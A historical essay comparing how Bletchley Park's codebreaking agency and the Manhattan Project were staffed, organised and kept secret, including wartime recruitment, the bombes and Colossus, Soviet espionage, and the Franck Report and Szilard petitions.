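Denniston had led the Admiralty's codebreakers in the First World War. When GC&CS opened in November 1919 it had 53 employees, half of them women in clerical and secretarial posts, and it hired few more people until the late 1930s. Several of Denniston's wartime colleagues had gone back to university jobs, where they could look out for promising students. He later wrote that they "knew the type required". *‘Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs’* (Smith, 2018) traces this network through Denniston's letters. In 1932 he asked a contact at Oxford to suggest recruits, and in 1935, when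 Britain and Italy were at odds over Abyssinia, he asked the same man for trustworthy people who knew Italian.

He was wary of anyone outside this circle. In 1938 he hesitated to tell the University of London about vacancies, complaining that its last few candidates had been unsuitable. He did not ask the women's colleges at Oxford and Cambridge about one post because he already had a female candidate in the office. He wanted young people with first-class degrees and steady nerves, and in 1937 he considered a man of 33 too old. A secret office could hardly advertise, and its recruiters assumed that a man from the right school and college would keep quiet. But John Cairncross, a Cambridge graduate who translated decrypts at Bletchley, passed them to Moscow.

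Recruitment through personal contacts continued into the war. In *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*, his London Review of Books review of veterans' accounts, Robin Gandy notes how often a tutor, or a tutor's friend, asked a student about secret work. Interviewers in London then asked whether the student played chess, did crosswords or spoke foreign languages. Harry Hinsley, later the official historian of British wartime intelligence, came from Cambridge with a first in the first part of his history course. According to Langhorne's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, he never completed his degree.

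Denniston had built the office around linguists, historians and classicists, who had done well against the ciphers of the First World War, but machine ciphers called for other skills. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) notes that GC&CS had begun recruiting mathematicians by 1929, ten years before the British learned what the Poles had done. The Polish example, which New Electronics' *Bletchley Park* gives as Denniston's reason for seeking mathematicians, can therefore explain only the last wave of recruitment. There were few mathematicians until 1939, when Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman arrived. Welchman, a Cambridge geometer, then recruited his own students, among them Joan Clarke and John Herivel, who both became notable codebreakers.

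Tutors could not supply the thousands of people Bletchley Park needed. As the government took firmer control of labour, probably after it extended conscription in December 1941, private approaches to universities also began to conflict with the official system. Recruiters turned to other universities, the civil service and above all the women's branches of the armed forces. The figures below come from Smith's studies of the agency.

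| Date | All staff | Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens) | Women's Auxiliary Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1,584 | 159 | 162 |
| December 1942 | 3,116 | 613 | 400 |
| December 1943 | 6,864 | 1,874 | – |
| December 1944 | over 10,000 | 2,546 | 1,553 |

The last total includes the agency's other sites as well as Bletchley Park, where 8,955 people worked in January 1945. About three quarters of the staff were women. Managers regarded codebreaking and translation as men's jobs and assigned very few women to either. They put most of the women on machines, communications and clerical work. Many of the servicewomen had simply told the authorities after basic training that they were willing to do "special duties".

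Selection was sometimes stricter for lower-ranking staff. Smith describes an RAF electrical engineer who sat a demanding exam and a Post Office engineer who had to demonstrate his skill on a range of equipment, while some cryptanalysts only had to impress an acquaintance over a drink.

The organisation theorist Christopher Grey, who wrote the standard study of how Bletchley worked, points out that thousands of people did a huge variety of jobs there. In *Christopher Grey on Decoding Organization and Book Reviews* (2013), he calls the image of a house full of male mathematical geniuses "very wide of the mark". *The secret listeners*, a talk published by The National Archives, gives a similar picture when it dwells on the "scruffy, distracted, improvisational genius" of Turing and a few colleagues.

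### From a wireless operator to a general

Following a single message makes the variety easier to see. Suppose a German air force unit in North Africa reported a fuel shortage late in 1942. A signaller enciphered the report on an Enigma machine and sent the ciphertext in Morse code.

Enciphered German messages were taken down by wireless operators of the Y Service, a network of listening stations that several ministries ran alongside GC&CS, with about 10,000 staff. One of the largest stations, Beaumanor in Leicestershire, had 196 radio sets and some 1,300 operators. Operators needed quick, accurate Morse and the patience to follow one faint station through interference. A wrong letter garbled only one letter of the decrypted text, but a missed letter garbled everything after it, because Enigma's rotors moved at every keystroke. The stations sent the messages to Bletchley by teleprinter or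 motorcycle.

At Bletchley, intercepted army and air force Enigma messages went to Hut 6, while Hut 8 did the same work for the navy. Clerks logged each message's frequency, time and call signs and sorted it with others from the same radio network, because all stations on a network used the same settings each day. A cryptanalyst then looked through the pile for a message that offered a crib. He needed some mathematics, a memory for the habits of German signallers, and the judgement to decide which crib deserved scarce time on a bombe. From the crib he drew a menu, a diagram of linked letters that showed how to wire the bombe.

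Wrens ran most of the bombes, many of them at outstations several miles away. They plugged up the back of the machine, set the drums and noted each position at which it stopped. The work was precise, noisy and dull, and it took ten operators to keep one bombe going round the clock. RAF mechanics kept the machines in repair. Staff in Hut 6 tested each stop, and when they found the right settings for a network, typists set up British cipher machines to imitate the German one and typed out that network's messages for the day. Once a cryptanalyst had solved one message, the typists could decrypt hundreds. This decryption accounted for most of Bletchley's output and most of its need for labour.

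The German text, still full of gaps, went next door to Hut 3, where people with excellent German filled in the missing letters and translated it. Advisers from the Army and the RAF worked out what the message meant, using indexes in which clerks had recorded every unit, officer and place mentioned in earlier messages. A fuel report that meant little by itself might show, when compared with a month of others, that an air group could not fly. A separate punched-card section, which the British Tabulating Machine Company ran under contract, employed about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians, and its records also helped the cryptanalysts find new cribs.

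A duty officer in Hut 3 decided who needed the information and how urgently. Signallers enciphered it again and sent it to the ministries in London, or by radio to a small unit at a headquarters abroad, where an officer showed it to the commander and a few of his staff. Churchill received his selection in locked boxes to which only he had the key, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Bletchley had to rely on the tact and self-restraint of these recipients to protect the source. A general who wanted to attack a target he knew of only from a decrypt usually had to send a reconnaissance aircraft first, so that the Germans would have another explanation.

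### Where a few people mattered

The exceptional people did their most important work before codebreaking became routine. In 1938 the Polish mathematicians who had worked out Enigma's wiring built a machine, the *bomba*, that searched for the daily settings by exploiting the German practice of enciphering each message's setting twice. At the end of that year the Germans added two rotors to the original three, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Polish bureau now needed ten times as many machines, which it could not afford. The Poles handed over their results to British and French codebreakers at a meeting in the Pyry forest near Warsaw in July 1939.

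Turing kept the Polish idea of a searching machine but relied on cribs instead of the doubly enciphered setting. *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* rates his method as far more powerful than the Polish one. It was also safer, because in May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the setting twice. But it would have been useless without the Enigma wiring, which GC&CS had failed to discover.

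Work on naval Enigma depended even more on individuals. In May 1938 GC&CS had given German naval traffic to one officer and one clerk, neither of them a cryptanalyst, and almost everyone thought the cipher unbreakable. Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, quotes Hugh Alexander, a chess champion who later ran Hut 8, on the two exceptions. Frank Birch, a historian who had broken codes in the previous war, thought it could be broken because it had to be. Turing thought so because breaking it would be interesting. He took up the problem when nobody else was working on it and, as he said, he could have it to himself. His choice is an unexpected example, within a military mission, of Bush's argument for leaving scientists to follow their own curiosity.

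Turing could design the bombe, but he needed others to get it funded. Birch and Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, fought for the £100,000 development budget against colleagues who had reason to hesitate, since nobody knew whether the machine would work. Each bombe had ten miles of wire and about a million soldered connections. When Travis's staff asked about twelve more in December 1940, the price was £7,500 each, enough in total to pay 225 junior cryptanalysts for a year.

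Bletchley needed an engineer from outside to develop Colossus, its machine for helping to break the German high command's teleprinter cipher. Early in 1942 William Tutte, a young Cambridge mathematician at Bletchley, used intercepted messages to work out the structure of the cipher machine, which nobody in Britain had seen. Finding the daily settings by hand was slow, so Bletchley tried a machine that compared two loops of paper tape, but the tapes stretched, tore and slipped out of step. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office Research Station in north London, proposed replacing one tape with about 1,500 electronic valves. Many at Bletchley expected so many valves to fail constantly, but Flowers knew from his work on telephone exchanges that valves were reliable if left switched on.

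Tommy Flowers's team delivered the first Colossus after eleven months, and it read 5,000 characters a second. The Post Office built ten. Bletchley's mathematicians had defined the problem exactly, but they lacked the experience Flowers had gained in the 1930s trying to make telephone exchanges electronic.

### Forty women and a letter

By June 1941 the codebreakers were reading U-boat messages, but they were running out of machines and people. GC&CS still had only six bombes that August, and Huts 6 and 8 competed for them. Birch had asked Travis in 1940, "Well can't we have 10 machines?" In November of that year the British Tabulating Machine Company, which built the bombes, had warned that it would fall behind unless GC&CS reduced its orders.

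Bletchley Park struggled for a time to get enough support staff. Churchill visited on 6 September 1941, and six weeks later Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry of Hut 6 wrote to him, bypassing Denniston and his superior, Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, they hoped to take advantage of the visit. They asked for very little in their *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 1941). About twenty clerks would let the punched-card section restart its night shift, whose loss was delaying the naval settings by at least twelve hours a day. About twenty typists would clear a backlog of air force messages from the Middle East. They also wanted the Wrens the authorities had promised them for testing the bombes' results.

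Churchill wrote "Action this day" on the letter and wanted them to have everything they needed "on extreme priority". On 18 November Menzies reported that staff were arriving quickly, though he had not yet met all of the demand.

GC&CS was short of forty clerks and typists because typists were scarce everywhere and the officials who allocated them did not know why these posts mattered. Secrecy, which helped Groves in Washington, worked against Denniston in Whitehall. Denniston also lacked Groves's standing and did not act as if he had it. Lack of money did not cause the shortage. Nobody knows what GC&CS cost in total, because ministries paid the people they had lent and officials hid other spending in unrelated accounts. Smith has traced nearly £12 million over the war, which excludes most of the pay of service staff and is less than the price of two battleships.

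### The change of February 1942

In their letter, the four codebreakers took care to clear Travis of blame but did not do the same for Denniston. Keith Jeffery, the official historian of MI6, links the letter directly to Denniston's removal. The reorganisation also had older causes, which Grey and the management scholar Andrew Sturdy set out in a 2008 article based on GC&CS's files.

The most serious problem was a dispute over what GC&CS was for. The Army and Air Ministry held that its job ended when it broke a cipher, and that their own intelligence staffs should interpret the results. People in Hut 3 replied that nobody could interpret a message properly without the indexes and the experience of reading thousands of others. The ministries and GC&CS also disagreed over who should tell the listening stations which frequencies to follow. Hut 3 became unworkable for a time, as officers from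 different services quarrelled with one another and with its head.

After asking an Army brigadier, W. E. van Cutsem, to investigate, Menzies divided the agency in February 1942. Denniston went to London to run the diplomatic and commercial work. Travis took over the military side at Bletchley and soon had new managers in several sections. Alexander succeeded Turing, a poor administrator, as head of Hut 8. Eric Jones, a former textile executive, eventually restored order in Hut 3 and later directed GCHQ, the post-war successor to GC&CS. Bletchley gradually won the argument about interpretation. By the middle of the war, the same organisation was breaking messages, interpreting them and influencing what the listening stations intercepted.

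Travis's managers also set up a committee to share out time on the bombes, about two years after the first one arrived. Grey found that the committee worked partly because several of its members had been friends before the war, so rivalry between the services mattered less there than elsewhere at Bletchley.

It is hard to say how much the new structure contributed to the later growth. Staff nearly doubled in the nine months after March 1942, and the number of bombe runs rose from 1,344 in 1941 to 4,655 in 1942 and 15,303 in 1944. But Churchill's order was also taking effect, the factory was delivering more machines, and the Americans had joined in. Denniston deserves some credit too. He had recruited the men who went over his head by his own methods, and the staff had already more than doubled in his last fifteen months.

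### Ten months without the U-boats

On 1 February 1942, in the same month as the reorganisation, U-boats in the Atlantic began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. Almost at once, Hut 8 could no longer read their messages.

The codebreakers understood the change well enough. The fourth rotor multiplied the number of positions by 26, so a search on the existing bombes might now take 150 days of machine time. GC&CS had twelve bombes. Using all of them to find one day's settings would have taken about two weeks and left Hut 6 with none for army and air force messages. Hut 8 had also lost its best source of cribs, because the German navy had just replaced the codebook that U-boats used for short weather reports.

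Hut 8's mathematicians went on reading the German navy's messages in home waters, where ships still used three rotors, but they could not read the four-rotor messages. Because the same people worked on both in the same building, the episode is an unusually clean test of what talent can do on its own. They lacked faster machines and a captured or guessable text, and cleverness could not quickly make up for either.

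Two teams tried to build the machines. The physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams designed an attachment for existing bombes, code-named Cobra, with a very fast fourth wheel and electronic sensing. Harold Keen, chief engineer at the tabulating company, designed a new four-wheel bombe, Mammoth. GC&CS backed both, as Groves was doing with his uranium plants, and planned 34 Cobras and six Mammoths because it expected Cobra to be quicker. In October the Cobra prototype failed. The engineers had concentrated on the electronics, but the fault was in the moving parts. Keen's first machine was under test by then, but no production model existed yet.

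On 30 October 1942 the destroyer HMS *Petard* forced the submarine U-559 to the surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier climbed inside and passed out documents, including the new weather codebook, until the submarine sank and drowned them both. The codebook restored Hut 8's cribs. Hut 8 also found that U-boats sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine behave like a three-rotor Enigma. The old bombes could therefore find most of the day's settings, and the rest took at most 26 trials. On 13 December Hut 8 read the Atlantic traffic for the first time in more than ten months.

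A change in the codebook could still have stopped the work, so the new machines remained necessary. They also caused a bitter quarrel. Flowers, whom Bletchley had brought in to improve the electronics, wanted to test his unit on Keen's machine. The machine broke down while Flowers's team was working with it in May 1943, and each side accused the other of incompetence. Welchman, who was in charge of mechanisation, sided with Keen and judged the case for valves "very weak indeed", while Flowers was building a computer out of them. Nigel de Grey, Travis's deputy, finally let the tests continue on condition that Flowers's engineers did not touch Keen's machines.

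Groves could choose between rival methods, but for months nobody at Bletchley with both the authority and the technical knowledge chose between the teams. By the end of 1943 there were 95 four-wheel bombes, 75 of them built by the US Navy and the National Cash Register Company in Ohio, which was producing two a week that autumn. Smith finds it inconceivable that the British would have done as well without them.

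The length of the blackout is more certain than the number of ships lost because of it. Allied shipping losses in 1942 were the worst of the war, but many ships sank off the American coast in the first half of the year while sailing without escorts, which reading the U-boats' orders would not have provided.

### How much of it did anyone plan?

Historians agree that Bletchley looked like a factory by 1944 but disagree about how it became one. Jon Agar, a historian of science, stresses its fine division of labour and its use of machines at every bottleneck, and credits technical specialists inside the British civil service with driving such changes. R. A. Ratcliff, who compared British and German signals intelligence, attributes Bletchley's success to centralisation and an intelligence "production line". Both accounts suggest that a government could copy the design.

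In his article on the bombes, Smith argues mainly against the view that scientists drove mechanisation. He points out that nothing happened in the decade after GC&CS began hiring mathematicians. The managers who pushed the bombe through were Birch, a historian, and Travis, a career naval officer. Nobody arranged to share the machines until quarrels over them had become intolerable. Smith concludes that the agency changed only when a crisis forced it to, and he cites Birch's description of GC&CS as a "rudderless vessel".

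In his later work, Smith more readily describes Bletchley Park in industrial terms. In *The Hidden History of Bletchley Park* (2015) he calls the wartime agency highly regimented and "highly typical" of its time, and his 2021 article classes it as an early form of Big Science, meaning large, state-funded research. His earlier and later views are compatible if the first describes how the agency developed and the second what it became, although his emphasis has clearly changed.

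Grey's account fits the evidence best because he describes Bletchley as a mixture of different kinds of organisation. Cryptanalysts and translators kept much of the informality of a college, while managers ran the machine rooms like a workshop and decided that communications staff needed "factory methods". Grey describes the two as "twisted together". Lamont (2012), in *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, reports Grey's suggestion that Bletchley may have succeeded because of its organisational chaos. She was struck by the flexibility gained by assigning large numbers of temporary staff to particular projects, a flexibility that more settled bureaucracies abroad may have prevented.

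The events of 1941 and 1942 support this only in part. Informality helped inside the codebreaking huts, where Turing could pick a problem nobody wanted and Welchman could bring in his students, but it did a good deal of harm between huts. It left two huts fighting over six bombes and a section without a night shift because it was twenty clerks short. Smith's crises explain when the agency changed better than what it changed into, since a crisis does not by itself produce a bombe design or a director able to get one built.

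### A shorter war

Hinsley gave the best-known estimate of the value of Bletchley's work. He thought that Ultra, the codename for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, had shortened the war but had not won it. Langhorne's memoir of him for the British Academy gives his estimate of the time saved as perhaps two years and certainly one. Hinsley argued that without Ultra the German general Erwin Rommel would have reached Alexandria, and the U-boats would have caused shortages serious enough to add a year to the war. His Cambridge lecture *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) gives a higher estimate of no less than two years and probably four.

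Few people knew the material better, and he had also worked at Bletchley throughout the war. But the gap between estimates of one year and four shows how little the records constrain the answer. They can show that a decrypt reached a general before a battle, but not what he would have done without it or how the Allies would have made up the loss, perhaps by moving more long-range aircraft to the Atlantic. The ten months of 1942 are the nearest thing to a test. Britain got through them, though at great cost and with decrypts still arriving from other fronts. Meanwhile, most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union, where Ultra had much less influence.

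The Manhattan Project also complicates the longer estimates, because a war in Europe that lasted beyond August 1945 would have continued after the United States had atomic bombs. Hinsley counted the use of the bomb among the questions that not even counterfactual historians could answer.

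## Secrecy, haste and control of the results: petitions, memoirs and security files

Secrecy shaped the daily work of both wartime programmes. It also limited who could object to what governments did with the results, and how much historians could find out afterwards. The British government kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so Hinsley and his old colleagues could not argue publicly before then about how far it had shortened the war.

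### Need to know

OSRD's modest security system was adequate while the uranium work consisted mainly of university contracts. According to a counterintelligence history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, it became inadequate in the spring of 1942, when the project began signing up industrial firms and, eventually, tens of thousands of workers.

Groves responded by restricting each worker to the information needed for their own task, a policy called compartmentalisation. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know they were making material for a bomb. In his memoir, Groves called the policy the heart of security. He also claimed that it made the project more efficient by keeping people to their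 own jobs.

Many scientists thought it did the opposite. In a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995), Churchill's science adviser Lord Cherwell recalled Leo Szilard complaining in May 1943 that the Americans had taken compartmentalisation too far. The physicist Richard Feynman described a more specific case in a 1975 talk. Officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and took care to store less than that in one place. But nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water, and the plant was full of uranium solutions. Los Alamos had to persuade the Army to let Feynman go and explain.

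Feynman's other example concerned the soldiers at Los Alamos who ran punched-card machines to calculate how implosion would behave, without knowing what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, they then completed nine problems in three months, after taking nine months to complete the previous three problems. Feynman may have exaggerated, and he had just taken over the group, so better management may explain part of the improvement.

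Los Alamos was the main exception to Groves's rule. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls around the laboratory in return for free discussion inside it. Under the rules he had settled by June 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, staff could see written material if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily, and he asked them only to think before they spoke. He also started a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering at Oak Ridge and Chicago, although Los Alamos needed that information.

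The physicist Ben Diven, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, remembered hundreds of people attending the colloquia, which he ranked among the most important things at the laboratory. The colloquia probably also made the reorganisation of August 1944 easier, because the people Oppenheimer moved already knew something of their new problems. In exchange, the residents lived behind two fences, and from December 1943 censors read their letters. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the area only in an emergency. The scientists were not especially careful, and night patrols picked up about thirty secret documents a week that someone had forgotten to lock away.

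Bletchley Park was closer to Groves's model. Staff signed the Official Secrets Act when they arrived, and a 1942 security notice told them not to talk about their work at meals, on the buses, in their lodgings or by their own fireside. They did not ask about other sections unless their own work depended on it. Hut 6 had to talk to Hut 3, which translated its decrypts, but a Wren at a bombe outstation often knew only that she must report each stop exactly. Many veterans recalled how hard it was to care about monotonous work whose results they never saw. This secrecy suited Bletchley better than it would have suited Los Alamos, because by 1942 most of Bletchley's staff were following known procedures rather than inventing new ones.

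### Who found out

Soviet intelligence had spies in both programmes. At Los Alamos, two scientists spied for Moscow without knowing about each other. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, handed over detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets material on implosion that confirmed and added to what Fuchs supplied.

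The colloquium probably widened what both men knew, but Fuchs's own job was to calculate how implosion worked, so no need-to-know rule could have kept the most valuable secret from him. David Greenglass, an Army machinist whose rank would have kept him out of the colloquium, still passed on sketches connected with the implosion explosives.

The hurry to build the bomb also weakened security. In November 1946 Groves wrote to David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty. Some had knowledge the project could not do without, and in other cases there had been no time to finish checking. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reads the letter largely as an attempt to shift responsibility for any future scandal to Lilienthal, but Groves did have to choose between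 strict security and getting the work done. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) foresees a similar conflict for a secret government AI project, which would have to keep out Chinese spies while perhaps half of the top researchers come originally from China.

The decrypts that John Cairncross passed to the Soviets from Bletchley included intelligence on German plans before the battle of Kursk in 1943. British officials were already sending Moscow some of this intelligence with the source disguised, so the greater danger was that the Soviets would learn the source and accidentally reveal it.

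Germany learned very little about either programme. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his messages, but his experts repeatedly assured him that Enigma was safe. The evidence of what Germans knew about the bomb comes mostly from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists for six months and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, suggested that some American amateur had fooled the authorities. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, believes most of them were truly surprised. He warns, however, that only an English translation of their conversations survives, that the men may have suspected the microphones, and that Kurt Diebner, who led a rival research group, said almost nothing.

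A better clue, because it was not written for an audience, is a list of questions that German intelligence radioed early in 1945 to an agent in the United States who was under FBI control. The questions were those of someone trying to build a small reactor. German intelligence wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water and how laboratories shielded people from neutrons. It did not ask about separating uranium, and it seems not to have known that the huge reactors at Hanford used graphite.

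Groves's precautions may deserve only part of the credit for keeping the project secret from Germany. Wellerstein argues that German espionage in the United States barely functioned and missed several leaks that had alarmed Groves. Secrecy could also reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he concluded that they must be working on a bomb. German scientists had access to the same journals and could have drawn that conclusion too.

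### The race with Germany

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, as the project was moving from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton warned Bush that the Germans might be dropping fission bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this and was assuming that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier. The assumption was cautious, but it was also convenient, because he wanted more resources for his laboratory. At about the same time, the German authorities were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort to pursue during the war. People who warn about a race to build advanced AI often cite this overestimate of the German program.

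By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not a serious threat, partly because its agents could easily keep track of Heisenberg and saw no sign of large plants. Groves would not rely on this, and wrote in January 1944 that he had to allow for a German bomb as long as there were reports of unexplained German uranium stocks. His caution was defensible, since failing to find a secret factory does not prove that there isn't one, but the same reasoning would have justified continuing the American project almost whatever the spies reported.

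The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists under Groves's command, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, it eventually captured most of the leading German nuclear scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of documents. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached the university at Strasbourg in November 1944, soon after French troops took the city. The German scientists there would not talk, but he found a large collection of papers, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves waited until the following spring for complete confirmation.

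The work continued because by then it had other purposes. Wellerstein uses the term "mission creep" to describe how a weapon meant to deter Hitler became, without much discussion, one to use against Japan. The change began before the Alsos findings. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to go off. A month later Bush told Roosevelt that using the bomb on Japan would change the emphasis of the programme. Few of the scientists heard about these discussions. Groves's biographer Stan Norris believes that Groves also tried to limit news of the Alsos findings so that the scientists would keep working.

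### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos once Germany was out of the race for the bomb. *Rotblat Account*, taken from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

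Security officers produced a thick file claiming that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had been meeting someone in Santa Fe without the Army's permission, though James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had agreed to it. Other details in the file were easy to disprove, and the head of security admitted that it was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box containing all his papers disappeared on the train to New York.

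He later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Many wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives, others feared for their careers, and he thought most were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown has since complicated the 1985 account. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In late 1944 French scientists on the project wanted to visit their old chief in Paris, a known Communist, and the row that followed gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone on his team who was not British. Brown therefore argues that Rotblat was partly forced out. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 version "but no less noble". Rotblat had said at first that he was leaving out personal matters,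 and that they were not unimportant. Shortly before his death he told Jeremy Bernstein, who reported it in The New York Review of Books in 2005, that he had decided to leave because of the news from Alsos, not Groves's remark.

A memoir like this is good evidence that an insider could see in 1944 that the original reason for the project had gone. It is much weaker evidence of why he acted, and weaker still of what several hundred colleagues thought, particularly because he could not discuss the matter with them when he left. Outside records can sometimes support a memory. Nobody else reported Groves's remark, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge.

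### Two appeals from Chicago

The organised objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its main work on reactors was finished, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that its scientists had more time for second thoughts than those at Los Alamos. On 2 June 1945 Compton briefed them on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the flurry of activity that followed, and on 11 June seven of the scientists, led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck, finished a report.

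Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. The basic science was common knowledge, Russia probably had uranium, and other countries might catch up in three or four years. A larger stockpile would not make Americans safe, because a rival afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States when it proposed one. The committee therefore suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island, after which the United States could use it on Japan if those nations and the American public approved.

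The report also contained an argument for readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should want it to start as late as possible, and using the first few bombs would start it at once.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Compton forwarded it with a note objecting that it ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. The four physicists advising the Interim Committee, Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, replied that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and the committee stood by its earlier advice. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which supports the report's estimate of how long the American lead would last but does not show that a demonstration would have led to an agreement. When Project officials released the report in 1946, they removed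 or altered several passages. They had also inked over a sentence in the original.

Szilard, who had signed Franck's report, next tried to reach the president directly. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), a version dated 3 July, asked him to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), which he sent to colleagues at the other sites, Szilard pointed out that people were condemning ordinary Germans for not having protested against Nazi crimes. He then softened the demand to attract more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Seventy people signed, including Szilard.

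Military officers stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it, telling him that scientists knew too little about politics to interfere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the Chicago copy from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and finally to Groves. Groves held it until August, when one of Stimson's assistants filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

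Groves had meanwhile written to Cherwell on 4 July, hoping to learn that Szilard had given away secrets in 1943. Cherwell answered that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness". Dannen also found two later lists of the signers in the petition's file that mark each person "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date their job ended. He concludes that officials used the lists to punish the signers. His suspicion is reasonable, but many people left Chicago after the war as the work ran down, and the lists alone cannot show who lost a job for signing.

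The number of signatures is equally hard to interpret. It leaves out people who agreed but were afraid to sign, and compartmentalisation kept most of the project's employees from knowing that they were helping to build a bomb. It also does not show how strongly the signatories felt. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled 150 of the Chicago scientists that month. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Only 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest. Later readers have disagreed about whether a "military demonstration in Japan" meant an attack on a city.

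### Silence after the war

Both governments kept most of the technical work secret after 1945, but the British said nothing at all. They broke up most of the Colossus machines, and Tommy Flowers burned his drawings on orders. GCHQ was still breaking ciphers and did not want other governments to know what was possible. As a result, historians wrote about the war for almost thirty years without mentioning Ultra. Flowers could not take credit for Colossus, and histories of computing named the American ENIAC as the first electronic computer.

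The long silence also made the memoirs that ended it less reliable. Winterbotham wrote *The Ultra Secret* without access to the files. He claimed that Churchill had known from Ultra that the Germans were about to bomb Coventry in November 1940 and had let it happen to protect the source. Records that the government opened later indicate that Churchill expected the raid to fall on London, but the story had already spread and many people still believe it. After Gordon Welchman published a more careful technical account in 1982, the American authorities withdrew his security clearance.

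The United States told the public a good deal about the bomb project within days of Hiroshima, then protected the rest through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power as "restricted data" until the Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. A physicist's new calculation about bombs was therefore secret from the moment he wrote it down, whereas a government normally has to decide to make a document secret. The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to start the project. During the war the government had already ordered inventors to keep thousands of patent applications secret, and economists have since measured the harm this did.

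Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners tried several times between 1947 and 1950 to relax the secrecy rules. Wellerstein attributes their failure mainly to the first Soviet test, the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb and the exposure of Fuchs, whom the rules had not stopped from spying.

### Who should decide

Critics conclude from these events that researchers who join a state mission lose control over what it produces. Wellerstein points out that officials deliberately limited wartime policy discussions to fewer than a dozen people. The scientists' bargaining position also weakened over time. In early 1943 Groves could not build Los Alamos without them, and when several refused to become Army officers, he gave way. By July 1945 they had solved the main problems, and he could set their petition aside. Researchers who want conditions on how a government uses their work would do better to ask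 for them before starting.

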